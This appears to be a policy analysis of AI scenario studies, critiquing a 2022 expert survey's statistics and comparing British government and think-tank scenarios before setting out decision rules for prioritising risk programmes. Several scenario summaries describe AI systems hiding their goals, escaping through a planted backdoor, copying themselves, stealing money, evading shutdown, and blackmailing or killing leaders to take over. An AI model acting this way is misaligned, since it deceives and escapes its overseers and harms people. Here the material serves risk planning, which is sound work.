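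A simpler explanation lies in the rating scale, which had five grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "even chance" in the middle. Someone who ticked "even chance" for all three timelines would produce a total of about 1.5, and the three diffusion ratings add up to 1.53. The ratings may therefore reflect the midpoint of the scale as much as respondents' beliefs about AI. They can still show which of two states respondents thought more likely, provided the gap is large. The gap between 0.43 for over 40 years and 0.42 for under 20 is too small to mean anything.

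Even the ranking of the timelines by likelihood is uncertain. *Instructions* described the middle option, 20 to 40 years, as development "before sometime between 2040 and 2070". A respondent could reasonably take this to mean any time before 2070, including the next 20 years. If everyone read it that way, the ratings would imply a 42% chance before 2040 and a 66% chance before 2070, which leaves 24% for the years between. The period the study reports as most likely would then be the least likely. Nobody can tell how many people read the option this way. The form also described "over 40 years" as development before 2040, apparently by mistake.

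*Instructions* had other problems. It gave two keys for converting its grades into percentages, so "very unlikely" meant 5–20% under one and 0–10% under the other. It asked respondents to assume that AI could reach radically transformative abilities this century, but then asked how likely AI was to remain about as capable as current systems. A follow-up post, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk Request for Participation*, reported changes to the survey's definitions, language and framing, so people who responded at different times may have answered slightly different questions.

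The survey asked which technical risk would be the most prominent and dangerous unsolved problem, so the 0.65 rating for influence-seeking concerns whether it will be the *main* technical risk. A respondent could think AI systems very likely to seek power but rate another problem higher. Kilian and colleagues nevertheless present the rating as a surprisingly high probability of power-seeking, in line with growing evidence that AI systems behave this way. Respondents gave goal misalignment 0.74 on the same question, so the two ratings add up to 1.39 even though only one risk can be the main one.

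Kilian and colleagues had expected fast takeoff to get a higher likelihood than 0.45. They thought this result and the low rating for centralised diffusion suggested that researchers were finding flaws in the standard argument about AI risk, in which a single system rapidly outgrows all the others. But the four takeoff states averaged 0.47, so respondents rated fast takeoff about as likely as the average state, and they rated it clearly likelier than slow takeoff. Showing that opinion had shifted would also require an earlier survey with the same question.

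### What the correlations measure

Kilian and colleagues next calculated correlations between factors. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and one near 1 means that high ratings for one factor go with high ratings for the other. The correlation was 0.994 between the dominant class of risk and the main technical risk, 0.993 between race dynamics and the first developer, and −0.76 between risk and governance.

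Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of each factor's states to get a single figure for the factor, so the calculation cannot show whether stronger governance goes with lower risk. If one respondent rates weak, moderate and strong governance at 80%, 50% and 20%, and another rates them at 20%, 50% and 80%, both have an average of 50% even though they hold opposite views about governance.

The averages would be useless even if respondents had given consistent probabilities. The probabilities of three states that exclude one another and cover every possibility add up to 100%, so their average is always 33%. Every respondent would have the same average for the factor, and there would be nothing to correlate. Any differences between respondents' averages mainly show who tends to give high ratings.

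Correlations between individual states avoid this problem. For example, people who rated fast takeoff highly tended to give arrival in over 40 years a low rating. But Kilian and colleagues also suggest that a change in one state could influence another, which does not follow from the correlations. If three respondents rate an arms race at 80%, 60% and 40% and fast takeoff at 70%, 50% and 30%, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet all three may believe that an arms race has no effect on takeoff. The first may simply be more pessimistic than the third. Conversely, if every respondent believed that an arms race would double the chance of fast takeoff, but they all gave identical ratings, the survey would find no correlation.

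The study also treated the states as a network, linking any two whose correlation was above 0.6. Two clusters appeared, joined by four states: system failures, goal misalignment, inner misalignment and arrival in 20 to 40 years. An algorithm that finds groups with unusually many internal links then divided the states into two communities. One included fast takeoff, arrival in under 20 years, an arms race, weak governance, centralised diffusion and influence-seeking. The other included cooperation, stronger governance, arrival in over 40 years and AI spread among many actors.

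The two communities make more sense as outlooks among the respondents, one of a sudden and dangerous race and the other of a slower and better-managed transition. Neither could be a future, and the second contains both moderate and strong international governance, which the survey offered as alternatives. The two outlooks are probably the most useful result of the network analysis, because a team choosing a panel to score influences between factors could check that both are represented.

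### Pairs that cannot interact

The study scored each pair by averaging the likelihood ratings of its two states. AGI had a rating of 0.51 and competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both would be between 6% and 51%, or 28% if the two were independent. Averaging therefore rates AGI with competitive takeoff as more likely than AGI alone, although adding a condition can never make an outcome more likely.

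Averaging impact causes a worse problem for a study of risk. The average of two numbers is never higher than the larger one, so no pair can be rated more dangerous than its more dangerous member. But some of the most important AI risks may come from combinations that are more dangerous than either factor alone, as in the earlier example where a catastrophe required both fast progress and rivalry. A respondent who believed this had no way to express it, and the averaging would have hidden it anyway.

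Convergence Analysis considers it an advantage that the study assumes the factors are related, making some combinations plausible and others not, rather than treating them as independent. The arithmetic gives little support to this, because anyone can calculate every pair's score from the averages for the individual states. Pairing the states therefore adds no information about how they are related.

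### How the computer grouped the pairs

The grouping used an algorithm called k-means. Each pair is a point on a chart, with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. The analyst chooses how many groups to make, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. It places a centre for each group on the chart.
2. It assigns every point to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its points.
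4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

The algorithm groups pairs with similar scores, whether or not they could belong to the same future. Calculated from the averages in the table, fast takeoff with arrival in over 40 years has an impact of 0.61 and a likelihood of 0.44, while competitive takeoff with centralised diffusion has an impact of 0.625 and a likelihood of 0.465. These scores are nearly the same, so k-means would normally put the two pairs in the same group. But the first pair describes a sudden leap in the second half of the century, and the second describes a race over months or years that leaves one developer in control.

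This helps to explain why Emergence is so extreme. Fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, early arrival and development in Asia all received impact ratings above 0.6 and likelihood ratings of 0.5 or less, and the scenario combines all four. Nobody asked respondents whether fast takeoff was more likely in Asia. Because the sample was mostly Western, the high impact rating for Asian development may also be better evidence of whom the respondents trusted than of where AI would be most dangerous.

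Sorting by score makes mixed futures hard to find. The only future with fast takeoff also has an arms race, and cooperation is not the main race dynamic in any of the four. A government could not use any of these scenarios to test whether an international agreement could cope with a sudden leap in AI.

In k-means, the analyst sets the number of groups, and a different number would have produced a different set of futures. Kilian and colleagues note that the method could produce as many as ten groups, so they claim too much when they say that their four futures "span the universe of plausible futures".

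### A consistency check that removed no contradictions

The study gives inconsistent counts of the states its 14 factors can take. The text usually gives 47 and sometimes 42, but the appendix defines 46. The figure of 15,116,544 combinations also implies 46, because it comes from four factors with four states each and ten with three.

The 46 states can form 981 pairs that combine different factors. The study reports using 1,120 pairs, even after removing redundant and inconsistent ones. The extra pairs probably come from three further states, all speculative ways superintelligence might emerge, such as the internet becoming intelligent as a whole. The appendix lists these states separately, *Instructions* covers them in a 15th question, and states labelled as superintelligence also appear in the network results. Adding the three states as a 15th factor gives 49 states and 1,119 pairs, one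 fewer than the study reports.

If this explanation is right, the consistency check removed duplicates and pairs within the same factor, but no contradictory pairs. Low capability and fast takeoff are one such pair. The study defines low capability as AI that stays roughly where it was in 2022, and fast takeoff as a leap to superintelligence within days at most, so they cannot both happen. A planner checking the pairs by hand would have discarded this one immediately.

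### The defence that the aim was exploration

Kilian and colleagues have an answer to much of this. They consider technological systems too complex to predict and present the study as an exploration of what could happen. *Instructions* also described the project to respondents as "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics". In a comment below the call for respondents, the graduate student who wrote *AI Alternative Futures* admitted that the survey was "rather ambiguous" and a first attempt.

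The defence works for some of the problems. A planner who wants only a range of futures to think about does not need timeline ratings that add up to 1, and a rough ranking may be enough. But the study also uses its ratings to call one future somewhat unlikely and others plausible, and to draw conclusions about changes in expert opinion. Convergence Analysis argues that the four futures can be no more accurate than the expert forecasts behind them. They are probably less accurate, because averaging and grouping removed information the experts had supplied.

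The method is also a weak way to explore possible futures. *AI Alternative Futures* aimed to find unusual combinations and perhaps new scenarios. Surprising futures often arise when two developments together have an effect that neither would have alone, and averages cannot reveal this. The study did produce some odd combinations. In Accelerating Change, progress comes mainly from embodiment (AI learning from real or simulated bodies or from new kinds of data), and safety standards improve despite fierce competition. Such combinations might prompt ideas, but drawing states at random and discarding the impossible combinations would supply similar prompts without a survey.

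### What has dated since 2022

Some of the four futures are now more out of date than others. Kilian and colleagues cited systems such as DALL-E 2, which made pictures from descriptions, as evidence of surprising progress. AI has since improved so much that the low-capability state, on which Balancing Act depends, no longer describes a possible future. States defined by comparison with "current systems" go out of date as soon as those systems improve. A fixed description, such as the length of task that AI can complete, would last longer.

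Arrival in 20 to 40 years is now much harder to defend as the most likely timeline, though it is still not an absurd forecast. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected AGI in 2050, within the 2022 survey's window of 2042 to 2062. But the panel used a much more demanding definition of AGI than the survey, which required only that AI be able to do most of the cognitive tasks a human can. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think that AI able to automate all white-collar work could well arrive before 2028.

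Three of the four futures have advanced AI arriving after 2042, so a planner who now expects it earlier cannot simply change the date. The only early future is Emergence, which also includes an overnight leap, an arms race and a non-Western developer. None of the four has AI arriving in the 2020s or 2030s through several years of fast but continuous progress at competing Western companies. Such a future was consistent with the survey, in which respondents rated moderate takeoff above fast takeoff and multipolar diffusion above centralised diffusion. It is missing because the clustering grouped early arrival with the other high-impact states.

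The survey also treats every date before 2040 as a single state, "under 20 years". For a government deciding what to fund, arrival in 2028 is very different from arrival in 2038, and much of the current disagreement is about dates within that period.

### What a new survey could keep

The list of factors is still useful. It separates things that people often conflate, such as how capable AI becomes and how many developers have it, and the appendix defines most states so that others can criticise or adapt the definitions. But two of the 14 factors, the dominant class of risk and the main technical risk, need different treatment. Respondents rated them just as they rated the timeline or the region. The study therefore assigned misuse to Balancing Act and power-seeking to Emergence on the basis of similar scores, although no respondent was asked how dangerous misuse or power-seeking would be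 in those futures.

Researchers could ask about this directly in a new survey. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* had experts divide their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in a scenario where organisations add no new AI-specific protections. Each expert's probabilities must sum to 100%, and all the experts are judging the same scenario. Repeating the question for a second scenario would show how they expect the risk to change.

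The same number of respondents could also have rated pairs of states. If each of the 79 had judged 25 pairs, every one of the 981 pairs would have received about two ratings, which is too few to measure disagreement. The organisers would do better to discard the contradictory pairs first and concentrate on perhaps 100 that matter most to the decision. Each of those would then receive about 20 ratings. The form would take longer than five minutes, and fewer people might finish it, but their answers would concern how the factors combine.

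## How the risks differ from one scenario to the next

In one of the British government's AI scenarios for 2030, an AI agent that misbehaves may delete its user's emails. In another, the leading AI system secretly resists human control while running critical systems. Both are failures of control, but preparing for the first would do little for a government that faced the second. Loss of control is therefore a differential risk, meaning one whose likelihood, severity, warning time or tractability (how much action helps) changes between scenarios, so that the ranking of risks changes too.

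### Four ways for a risk to vary

The scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 contain an example of each kind of variation.

A risk can be more likely in one scenario than in another even if AI is equally capable in both. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but a damaging cyberattack is more likely in Open Frontier. There, anyone can download models that are nearly as good as the best and easily remove their safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attacks.

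The deleted emails in Slow Burn and the harm from the system in Take-Off differ in severity. The office thinks the harm in Take-Off could, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's existence.

Warning time depends on how visible the failures are. In Open Frontier, rogue AI systems cause service outages, so people know that something is wrong. In Take-Off, officials face a more dangerous system with less warning. The system hides its goals, its incidents look isolated, attempts to fix it seem to work, and nobody can verify its reasoning.

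How tractable a risk is depends partly on who makes the technology. In Augmented Growth, American companies build the leading systems, and safety standards shared by Western allies generally work. The same standards would achieve much less in Open Frontier, where most countries outside the United States and Europe use Chinese systems that Western regulators have little influence over.

An average across scenarios hides these differences in risk. Suppose a government considers two futures equally likely, one in which powerful AI is widely available and one in which a few organisations tightly control it. The government scores the harm it expects from three risks in each future.

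| | Widely available | Tightly held | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Misuse | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Labour displacement | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Concentration of power ranks first among the risks on average, but last in one of the two scenarios. Labour displacement ranks second in both scenarios, yet last on average.

The average is still the right measure of expected harm, but to decide what to fund, the government needs to know how much harm each programme would prevent. Suppose competition law could halve the harm from concentrated power if AI is widely available, but could do nothing once a few organisations are too strong to challenge. The law would prevent 0.5 points of harm in one future and none in the other, or 0.25 on average. A retraining scheme that removed a quarter of the harm from labour displacement would prevent 1 point in each future, four times the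 average for competition law, even though labour displacement is the lowest-ranked risk.

### Risks in the British scenarios

The British scenarios have no separate factor for conflict or concentration of power, but the narratives describe both in places. The table below shows the state of each risk in 2030, with "not described" where a scenario does not cover the risk.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Labour displacement | Concentration of power | Conflict |
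|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Cyberattacks are common but mostly contained; fake media erodes trust in elections | Agents sometimes act unexpectedly, with limited fallout | Mostly junior and routine roles | Not described; price competition keeps AI affordable | Frequent state cyberattacks, but no major escalation |
| **Open Frontier** | States and criminals launch frequent attacks that outpace defences | Rogue systems occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown | Many layoffs in exposed sectors; most people find other work, often for less pay | Many developers compete, but China sets standards in most regions | Cyberwarfare drives escalation; fighting in East Asia limits chip supplies |
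| **Augmented Growth** | Defences stop most large-scale threats | Systems generally act as intended | Unemployment is stable | Several American companies lead; richer countries pull ahead | Rivalry and suspected cheating on standards; armed conflict not described |
| **Transformation Economy** | Serious incidents persist | Systems generally act as intended, but people overrule them less and less | Unemployment reaches recession levels; half of displaced workers find new jobs | Two American companies dominate | Not described |
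| **Take-Off** | Severe harm is possible if terrorists obtain the technology | The leading system conceals its goals and controls critical systems | Unemployment exceeds recession levels | An American public-private partnership controls the best systems | An arms race as tense as the Cold War, with a risk of miscalculation |

The Government Office for Science says that each narrative concentrates on its most pressing issues and that a point raised in one may apply to all, so a scenario may carry a risk that its narrative does not mention. Still, it is surprising that the Transformation Economy narrative does not mention conflict, because the office gives that scenario the lowest score for global cooperation, the same as Take-Off. That score stands for rivalry that drives fragmentation and conflict. The narrative describes only countries such as Britain becoming dependent on foreign technology.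 A defence ministry that selected scenarios by score would expect both to describe a dangerous rivalry, but only Take-Off does.

The scenarios also treat concentrated power mainly as a matter of which companies and countries lead. None describes a government using AI to entrench itself against its citizens, so a department worried about that would have to write its own variation.

Scenarios with a higher risk of misuse tend to have a lower risk of concentrated power. Open Frontier has the most competition between developers and the least control over attackers. In Take-Off, notable developers stop publishing their models, partly to prevent misuse, and this leaves a single partnership with extreme power. Augmented Growth avoids the worst of both risks, so the trade-off is not inevitable, but that outcome depends heavily on effective defences and international cooperation, and a government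 could not count on either.

### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells five stories with two endings each, which shows how the same beginning can lead to different risks.

| Story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| **The Plateau:** AI progress slows for lack of data and investment | *A bright winter:* cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services defend themselves | *Decentralised mayhem:* researchers break the safeguards on a public model, and hackers attack businesses and local governments |
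| **Big AI:** a few American companies sell capable agents | *The agent economy:* a European rival and public models give users alternatives, while many office workers struggle | *Silicon blackmail:* the companies threaten to leave Europe unless it weakens its rules |
| **Diplomacy:** an AI agent escapes and steals money, and governments respond | *Licensed utopia:* researchers learn to keep AI under control, and a treaty gives a few licensed companies great power | *Unstable pause:* safety research stalls, and the United States and China edge back into competition |
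| **Arms Race:** the United States and China run rival state projects | *Hot war:* China invades Taiwan, and automated systems order strikes within seconds | *Multipolar world:* a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce that nobody can fully verify |
| **Take-off:** AI takes over its own development | *The cognitive revolution:* people become rich but no longer run the world | *Loss of control:* AI systems that had only seemed loyal kill or blackmail leaders and take over |

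The British scenarios and the centre's both include a race in which safety comes second, and an AI system that hides its real goals until people depend on it. Their most important disagreement is about what happens if progress slows.

In The Plateau, talk of an arms race fades because officials no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military edge. In Open Frontier, rivalry continues and helps slow progress, because conflict disrupts the supply of computing power. Someone relying on The Plateau would therefore find a slowdown reassuring, when in Open Frontier it could be a symptom of war. The two teams also disagree about whether AI can escape human control in a slower world. In Open Frontier, rogue systems pursue their own objectives, while in The Plateau the people using AI do the damage.

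The two sets of scenarios also differ on jobs. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote employee's work, yet unemployment stays stable because firms expand output and people remain involved in most tasks. In the centre's stories, many people generally lose their jobs to comparably capable agents. The centre did not use job loss as a factor, which may be why it did not explore a more hopeful outcome for jobs. However, the centre includes a version of very rapid progress in which AI continues to look after people, although not solely in their interest, and the British set has no counterpart to this.

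Some apparent disagreements arise because the scenarios end at different dates. The British narratives stop in 2030 and give only a brief outlook to 2040, whereas most of the centre's end between 2029 and 2032, and one has an epilogue that runs to 2196. In the British Take-Off, the hidden system already controls critical infrastructure in 2030 but has not yet caused the worst harm. In the centre's *Loss of control*, the system strikes in early 2032. These could be the same future at two moments, so a planner who compared the harm in each would wrongly conclude that the British team was more optimistic.

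### Risks that appear everywhere and risks that need a particular future

Misuse is the clearest example of a risk common to all the scenarios. People use AI maliciously in all five British scenarios, and each of the centre's stories includes deliberate attacks or a serious fear of them. The severity varies widely. Defences contain most of the misuse in Slow Burn, Augmented Growth and *A bright winter*, but in the centre's Take-off, terrorists use a public model to design a virus, and cancelled flights and a lockdown only just prevent a pandemic. Some preparation for misuse is therefore useful in every scenario, but how much and what kind depend on which one occurs.

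Some disruption to work is equally common, but in the British set mass unemployment occurs only in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. War between great powers, domination by one or two organisations and a catastrophic loss of control also occur only in some scenarios. A milder loss of control occurs in Open Frontier and Diplomacy as well as in the two scenarios of very rapid progress, so a planner thinking only about superintelligence would underestimate how often it happens.

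Excessive dependence on AI is easy to overlook because neither team made it a factor. Many young people in Slow Burn rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy. In Augmented Growth, many workers cannot do their jobs when the systems fail, and in Take-Off most people approve AI recommendations that they struggle to understand. The centre describes addictive companions even in The Plateau. The Government Office for Science lists human dependence among the risks that could cause significant harm even if AI does not improve dramatically.

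The number of scenarios in which a risk appears shows what the writers thought worth including, not how probable the risk is. The five British scenarios leave out British policy, so effective policy might still prevent a risk that appears in all of them.

### How one risk changes another

Harm of one kind often changes the chance of another, even though a table of risks lists them in separate columns. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) explores these effects as part of structural risk, and goes further than the 2022 survey Kilian led.

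Kilian distinguishes three patterns:

- Social conditions can come first, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- An AI system can come first and change society, as many people believe social media algorithms have done by pushing users towards extreme content.
- The two can reinforce each other in a harmful loop.

He admits that it is somewhat unclear which comes first, but he considers some loops dangerous enough to deserve their own category.

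The centre's Diplomacy story contains all three. To meet demand, a company runs its new agent, Nova, on less secure servers belonging to other firms. A user presses Nova to make quick profits, and Nova escapes through a backdoor it had planted earlier. Its copies collect about $140,000, mostly through scams and small thefts of cryptocurrency. Policymakers had paid little attention a year before, when researchers showed that a similar model had nearly copied itself to an outside server, but they take notice after the theft. Governments fund safety research and set up a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents, and the two countries later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models.

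In *Unstable pause*, a limited accident leads to stronger safeguards, as it does in *Augmented Growth*, where dangerous incidents drive both technical progress and international standards. But the ban on releases in *Unstable pause* also prevents researchers outside the leading companies from studying the most advanced systems, so their safety work suffers. Fear of falling behind eventually brings both governments back to the race.

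Warnings do not always lead to action, either. In the British Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an external server, which is almost exactly what alarmed the world in Diplomacy. Officials dismiss the concerns because they are in an arms race and the system is good at deceiving them. An accident seems more likely to improve safety if it is visible, if investigators can trace it to an AI system and if governments are not too afraid of one another to slow down. All three conditions hold in Diplomacy, where the theft is also large enough to frighten people but too small to do lasting damage. Real accidents may not have all these features, and a government would do better to require companies to report near misses than to hope for an accident that does.

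Misuse can weaken the institutions that people will need later. In *Decentralised mayhem*, relations between the major powers deteriorate as each tends to ignore attacks on its rivals, and mostly Western countries attend the next AI summit. The attacks prompt NATO and the European Union to strengthen their cyber defences, but they also make a global agreement harder to reach. *Slow Burn* suggests that institutions could weaken more gradually, as hostile states use AI to persuade voters and erode trust in democracy. The Government Office for Science separately warns that a later breakthrough could find institutions unprepared. If both happened, a government that its citizens no longer trusted would have to manage the breakthrough.

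Labour displacement can contribute to loss of control over AI. In the Take-Off scenario, most people can no longer add much to cognitive work, so those who nominally sign off decisions almost always approve what AI recommends. This gives a system with the wrong goals more freedom to pursue them. An employment ministry and an AI safety agency would normally plan for these problems separately.

Better safety methods can increase some risks. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that companies with better ways of controlling AI might let it automate more of their research, and that a country confident in its control might use AI in cyberwarfare. The methods would still make each use less dangerous, but people might respond by using AI in riskier ways. The total risk would fall only if the first effect were larger than the second.

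Kilian concludes that such interactions are a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security than accidents or malicious actors. That comparison is hard to make because, by his own account, structural forces do much of their harm through accidents and misuse. If a company rushes out an untested model and it fails, the damage is both structural and accidental. The distinction is more useful for deciding what to change, since an agreement that eased the competition might stop several bad releases where testing might stop one.

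### Whether misalignment can wait

One assumption the Centre for Future Generations used to discard combinations is that misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developer did not intend, is less critical where AI cannot yet automate AI research. The centre defines automating AI research as at least tripling the speed of that research. Assuming that misalignment is less critical in these cases also affects how a planner would rank all of these risks.

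The centre's own Big AI story is a reason to doubt this. AI in that story speeds up research by about 50% in the early stages, and in *Silicon blackmail* it still cannot come up with promising hypotheses by 2028. Yet agents manage legal reviews, personnel and product strategy inside the largest companies. An agent with the wrong goals could do serious damage from that position without superhuman abilities. The damage would depend on how much access people had given it, how many copies were running and how closely people monitored it.

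Nova also escapes early, when companies in the story are already using AI to speed up their research but before the centre describes AI as automating parts of it. In Open Frontier, where AI has not fully automated research, rogue systems coordinate vast numbers of copies and become more capable over time. This is not quite a counterexample, because AI might triple the speed of research without fully automating it. But it shows that the British team, which had an extra year of evidence, thought people would still need to worry about control if progress slowed.

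These harms are limited compared with those in *Loss of control*, where the AI takes over the world. Nova steals $140,000, and the rogue systems in Open Frontier cause outages. The centre says only that misalignment is *less* critical without automated research, and it is probably right about severity.

A small loss is weak evidence that a system was harmless, however. The agent may have been incapable of doing more, or somebody may have stopped it in time. In Nova's case, researchers at a non-profit noticed that several scams used similar language, but by then copies were running in several countries. Anyone investigating a real incident in which an agent exceeds its authority has to ask how far it got, what stopped it, and whether that would stop a more capable successor. It may not if the agent was limited only by its lack of skill.

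The assumption also wrongly implies that a risk's severity alone determines its priority. Before AI automates research, a misaligned system can probably do less harm, but people have more time to study it and a better chance of understanding what they find. Once research moves at three times its former speed, as in the centre's Take-off, safety researchers have to rely on AI tools that they do not fully understand. A government that waited until misalignment was most dangerous before funding work on it would therefore achieve the least with its money.

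## Deciding which risks to prioritise

Once a government has estimated how much harm each programme would prevent in each scenario, it needs a rule for choosing between programmes that do well in different scenarios. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which require different information and can lead to different choices from the same estimates.

### One table and three rules

Suppose officials can fund only one of three programmes. Misuse defence would protect computer networks and public health from attackers who use AI. Coordination would fund agreements between countries and between developers, and inspectors to check them. Loss-of-control research would look for ways to keep advanced AI under human control. The officials consider three futures and score each programme by the harm it would avoid. All the figures are invented.

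| Harm avoided | Slow and open | Steady and competitive | Fast and centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse defence | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Coordination | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Loss-of-control research | 1 | 2 | 9 |

To find a programme's expected value, the officials multiply its score in each scenario by that scenario's probability and add the results. If they consider the three scenarios equally likely, coordination comes first with 4.33, and the other two programmes tie at 4.

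Choosing by worst case means comparing each programme's lowest score, without using probabilities. Coordination again ranks first, because it avoids at least 3 points of harm in every scenario, while each of the others avoids only 1 point in its worst scenario.

Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best option for that scenario would have achieved. In the slow and open future, coordination avoids 3 points of harm and misuse defence avoids 8, so the regret from choosing coordination is 5.

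| Regret | Slow and open | Steady and competitive | Fast and centralised | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse defence | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Coordination | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss-of-control research | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Under the rule of least maximum regret, the officials choose the programme whose largest regret is smallest, which is coordination.

The three rules agree here partly because the officials gave each future the same probability. Suppose instead that the fast and centralised future has probability p and the other two share the rest equally. The expected values are then:

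- misuse defence: 5.5 − 4.5p
- coordination: 4.5 − 0.5p
- loss-of-control research: 1.5 + 7.5p

Misuse defence has the highest expected value if p is below 25%, coordination if p is between 25% and 37.5%, and loss-of-control research if p is above 37.5%. The officials therefore only need to know which of these ranges p falls in.

The equal split between the other two futures is also an assumption, but the officials can check how much their ranking depends on it. Misuse defence ranks above coordination whenever the slow and open future has more than a 37.5% chance, however the remaining probability is divided. Loss-of-control research cannot come first if the fast future has less than about a 36% chance, and always comes first if it has more than about 47%. Between those figures, whether it comes first depends on the split between the other two futures.

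### What each rule assumes

Using expected value to set priorities requires a probability for every scenario and a single scale for every kind of harm. It also ranks a programme that is certain to avoid 5 points of harm equally with one that has an even chance of avoiding 10 points or none. A government that especially fears disasters may not want to rank them equally.

Worst-case choice needs no probabilities, but its result depends on whether officials measure the harm avoided or the harm that remains. The table shows harm avoided, and coordination wins on that measure because its smallest benefit across the futures is larger than that of any other programme. Suppose that without any programme the harm would be 15 points in each of the first two futures and 30 in the fast one. The fast future is then the worst outcome whichever programme they fund, with 29 points of harm remaining after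 misuse defence, 26 after coordination and 21 after loss-of-control research, so worst-case choice favours the research. Switching measures does not affect regret or the ranking by expected value, because the initial harm in each future is the same for every programme.

Choosing the option with the least maximum regret also requires no probabilities, but the result depends on which options are available. Suppose someone proposes a ban on public AI models that would avoid 14 points of harm in the slow and open future and none in the others. The maximum regrets become 8 for misuse defence, 9 for the ban, 11 for coordination and 13 for loss-of-control research. Misuse defence now beats coordination, even though the officials rejected the ban and learned nothing new about the other options.

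A government can often divide its money among programmes. If a third of the budget produces a third of each programme's effect, an equal division avoids 4 points of harm in the slow future, 3.67 in the steady one and 4.67 in the fast one. Its lowest score is higher than coordination's, and its maximum regret is only 4.33. However, its expected value when the futures are equally likely is slightly lower, at 4.11 instead of 4.33. Dividing the money works better if the first part of each programme's budget achieves the most, but worse if a programme achieves nothing below a certain size.

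### Robust decision making

Analysts who use these rules usually begin with a fixed list of options. In robust decision making, they also look for ways to improve the options. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the approach as using computers to reach better decisions under deep uncertainty, without requiring better predictions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and the main uncertainties.
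2. Analysts run each option through a model in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They find the conditions that best distinguish the futures where an option meets its goals from those where it fails.
4. They compare the trade-offs between options, redesign the weak ones and test them again.

In this approach, planners start with a plan and ask what would make it fail, whereas they usually try to agree on probabilities before choosing a plan. People can often agree on what would make a plan fail even if they disagree about how likely that is.

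An early study used the approach to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The analysts selected 1,611 futures from a model with 30 uncertain inputs. All matched the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. The combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust, with low regret in a wide range of futures.

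Which programme counts as robust depends on how the term is defined. If the officials in the invented example require a programme to avoid at least 3 points of harm, coordination succeeds in all three futures, misuse defence in two and loss-of-control research in one. If they require a regret of no more than 3, misuse defence succeeds in two futures and the others in only one each. Users of robust decision making choose the criterion as part of the discussion, so the people making the decision can see what they are choosing. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) also describes the analysis as covering several objectives, so a government could compare deaths and lost jobs separately instead of combining them in one score.

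The approach is harder to apply to AI than to climate policy. The climate analysts could reject any version of their model that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic data. Nobody has comparable records of how governments respond to AI that does most human work. A similar model for AI could simulate thousands of futures, but if its main assumptions were guesses, the number of runs would make the result look more reliable than it was.

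### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues piloted a version that uses human ratings instead of a simulation in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They rated what a government can do in a crisis. Each capability consists of an action and its target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use.

The pilot covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. For each class, the team chose three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether AI is concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has already begun to improve itself repeatedly. The team used this method to avoid the bias of an earlier American planning exercise, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved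 terrorism. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one, so the collection still leans towards disasters.

The raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then use two three-point scales.

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability |
| Deployable (gate) | Whether a competent government could use it in time without specific preparation |
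| Necessary (gate) | Whether the response would fail without it |
| Effectiveness (scale) | How much it would change the course of the crisis |
| Externalities (scale) | How much harm its use would cause, beyond money and effort |

Each of five decision rules then counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, no severe side effects |
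| Decisive-only | Highly effective, no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst-case | Necessary and at least partly effective in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Some of these names are confusing. For example, a capability is called "no-regret" if it helps without doing severe damage, whereas calculating its regret would mean comparing it with the best alternative.

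Most of the rules produced similar rankings. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Containing AI systems already in use satisfied it in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions satisfied it in only 4%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the pattern held in a full study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept.

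Some of the agreement follows from how the team defined the rules. Any capability that passes do-no-harm in a scenario also passes no-regret, and any that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. A capability can pass all four rules while being only partly effective. The one rule with a higher standard for effectiveness produced the different ranking, so a government still has to decide whether it wants help in many crises or a decisive tool for a few.

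The evidence is also very limited. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used only its own members as raters. Rating the other 52 could change the order completely. Only seven scenarios counted as existential, so a single judgement could noticeably alter the worst-case results. Rating every capability in 28 scenarios would mean assessing 1,820 combinations, preferably with several experts for each. Mengesha and colleagues say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. The pilot is better evidence that the procedure can be carried out than that a government should follow its results.

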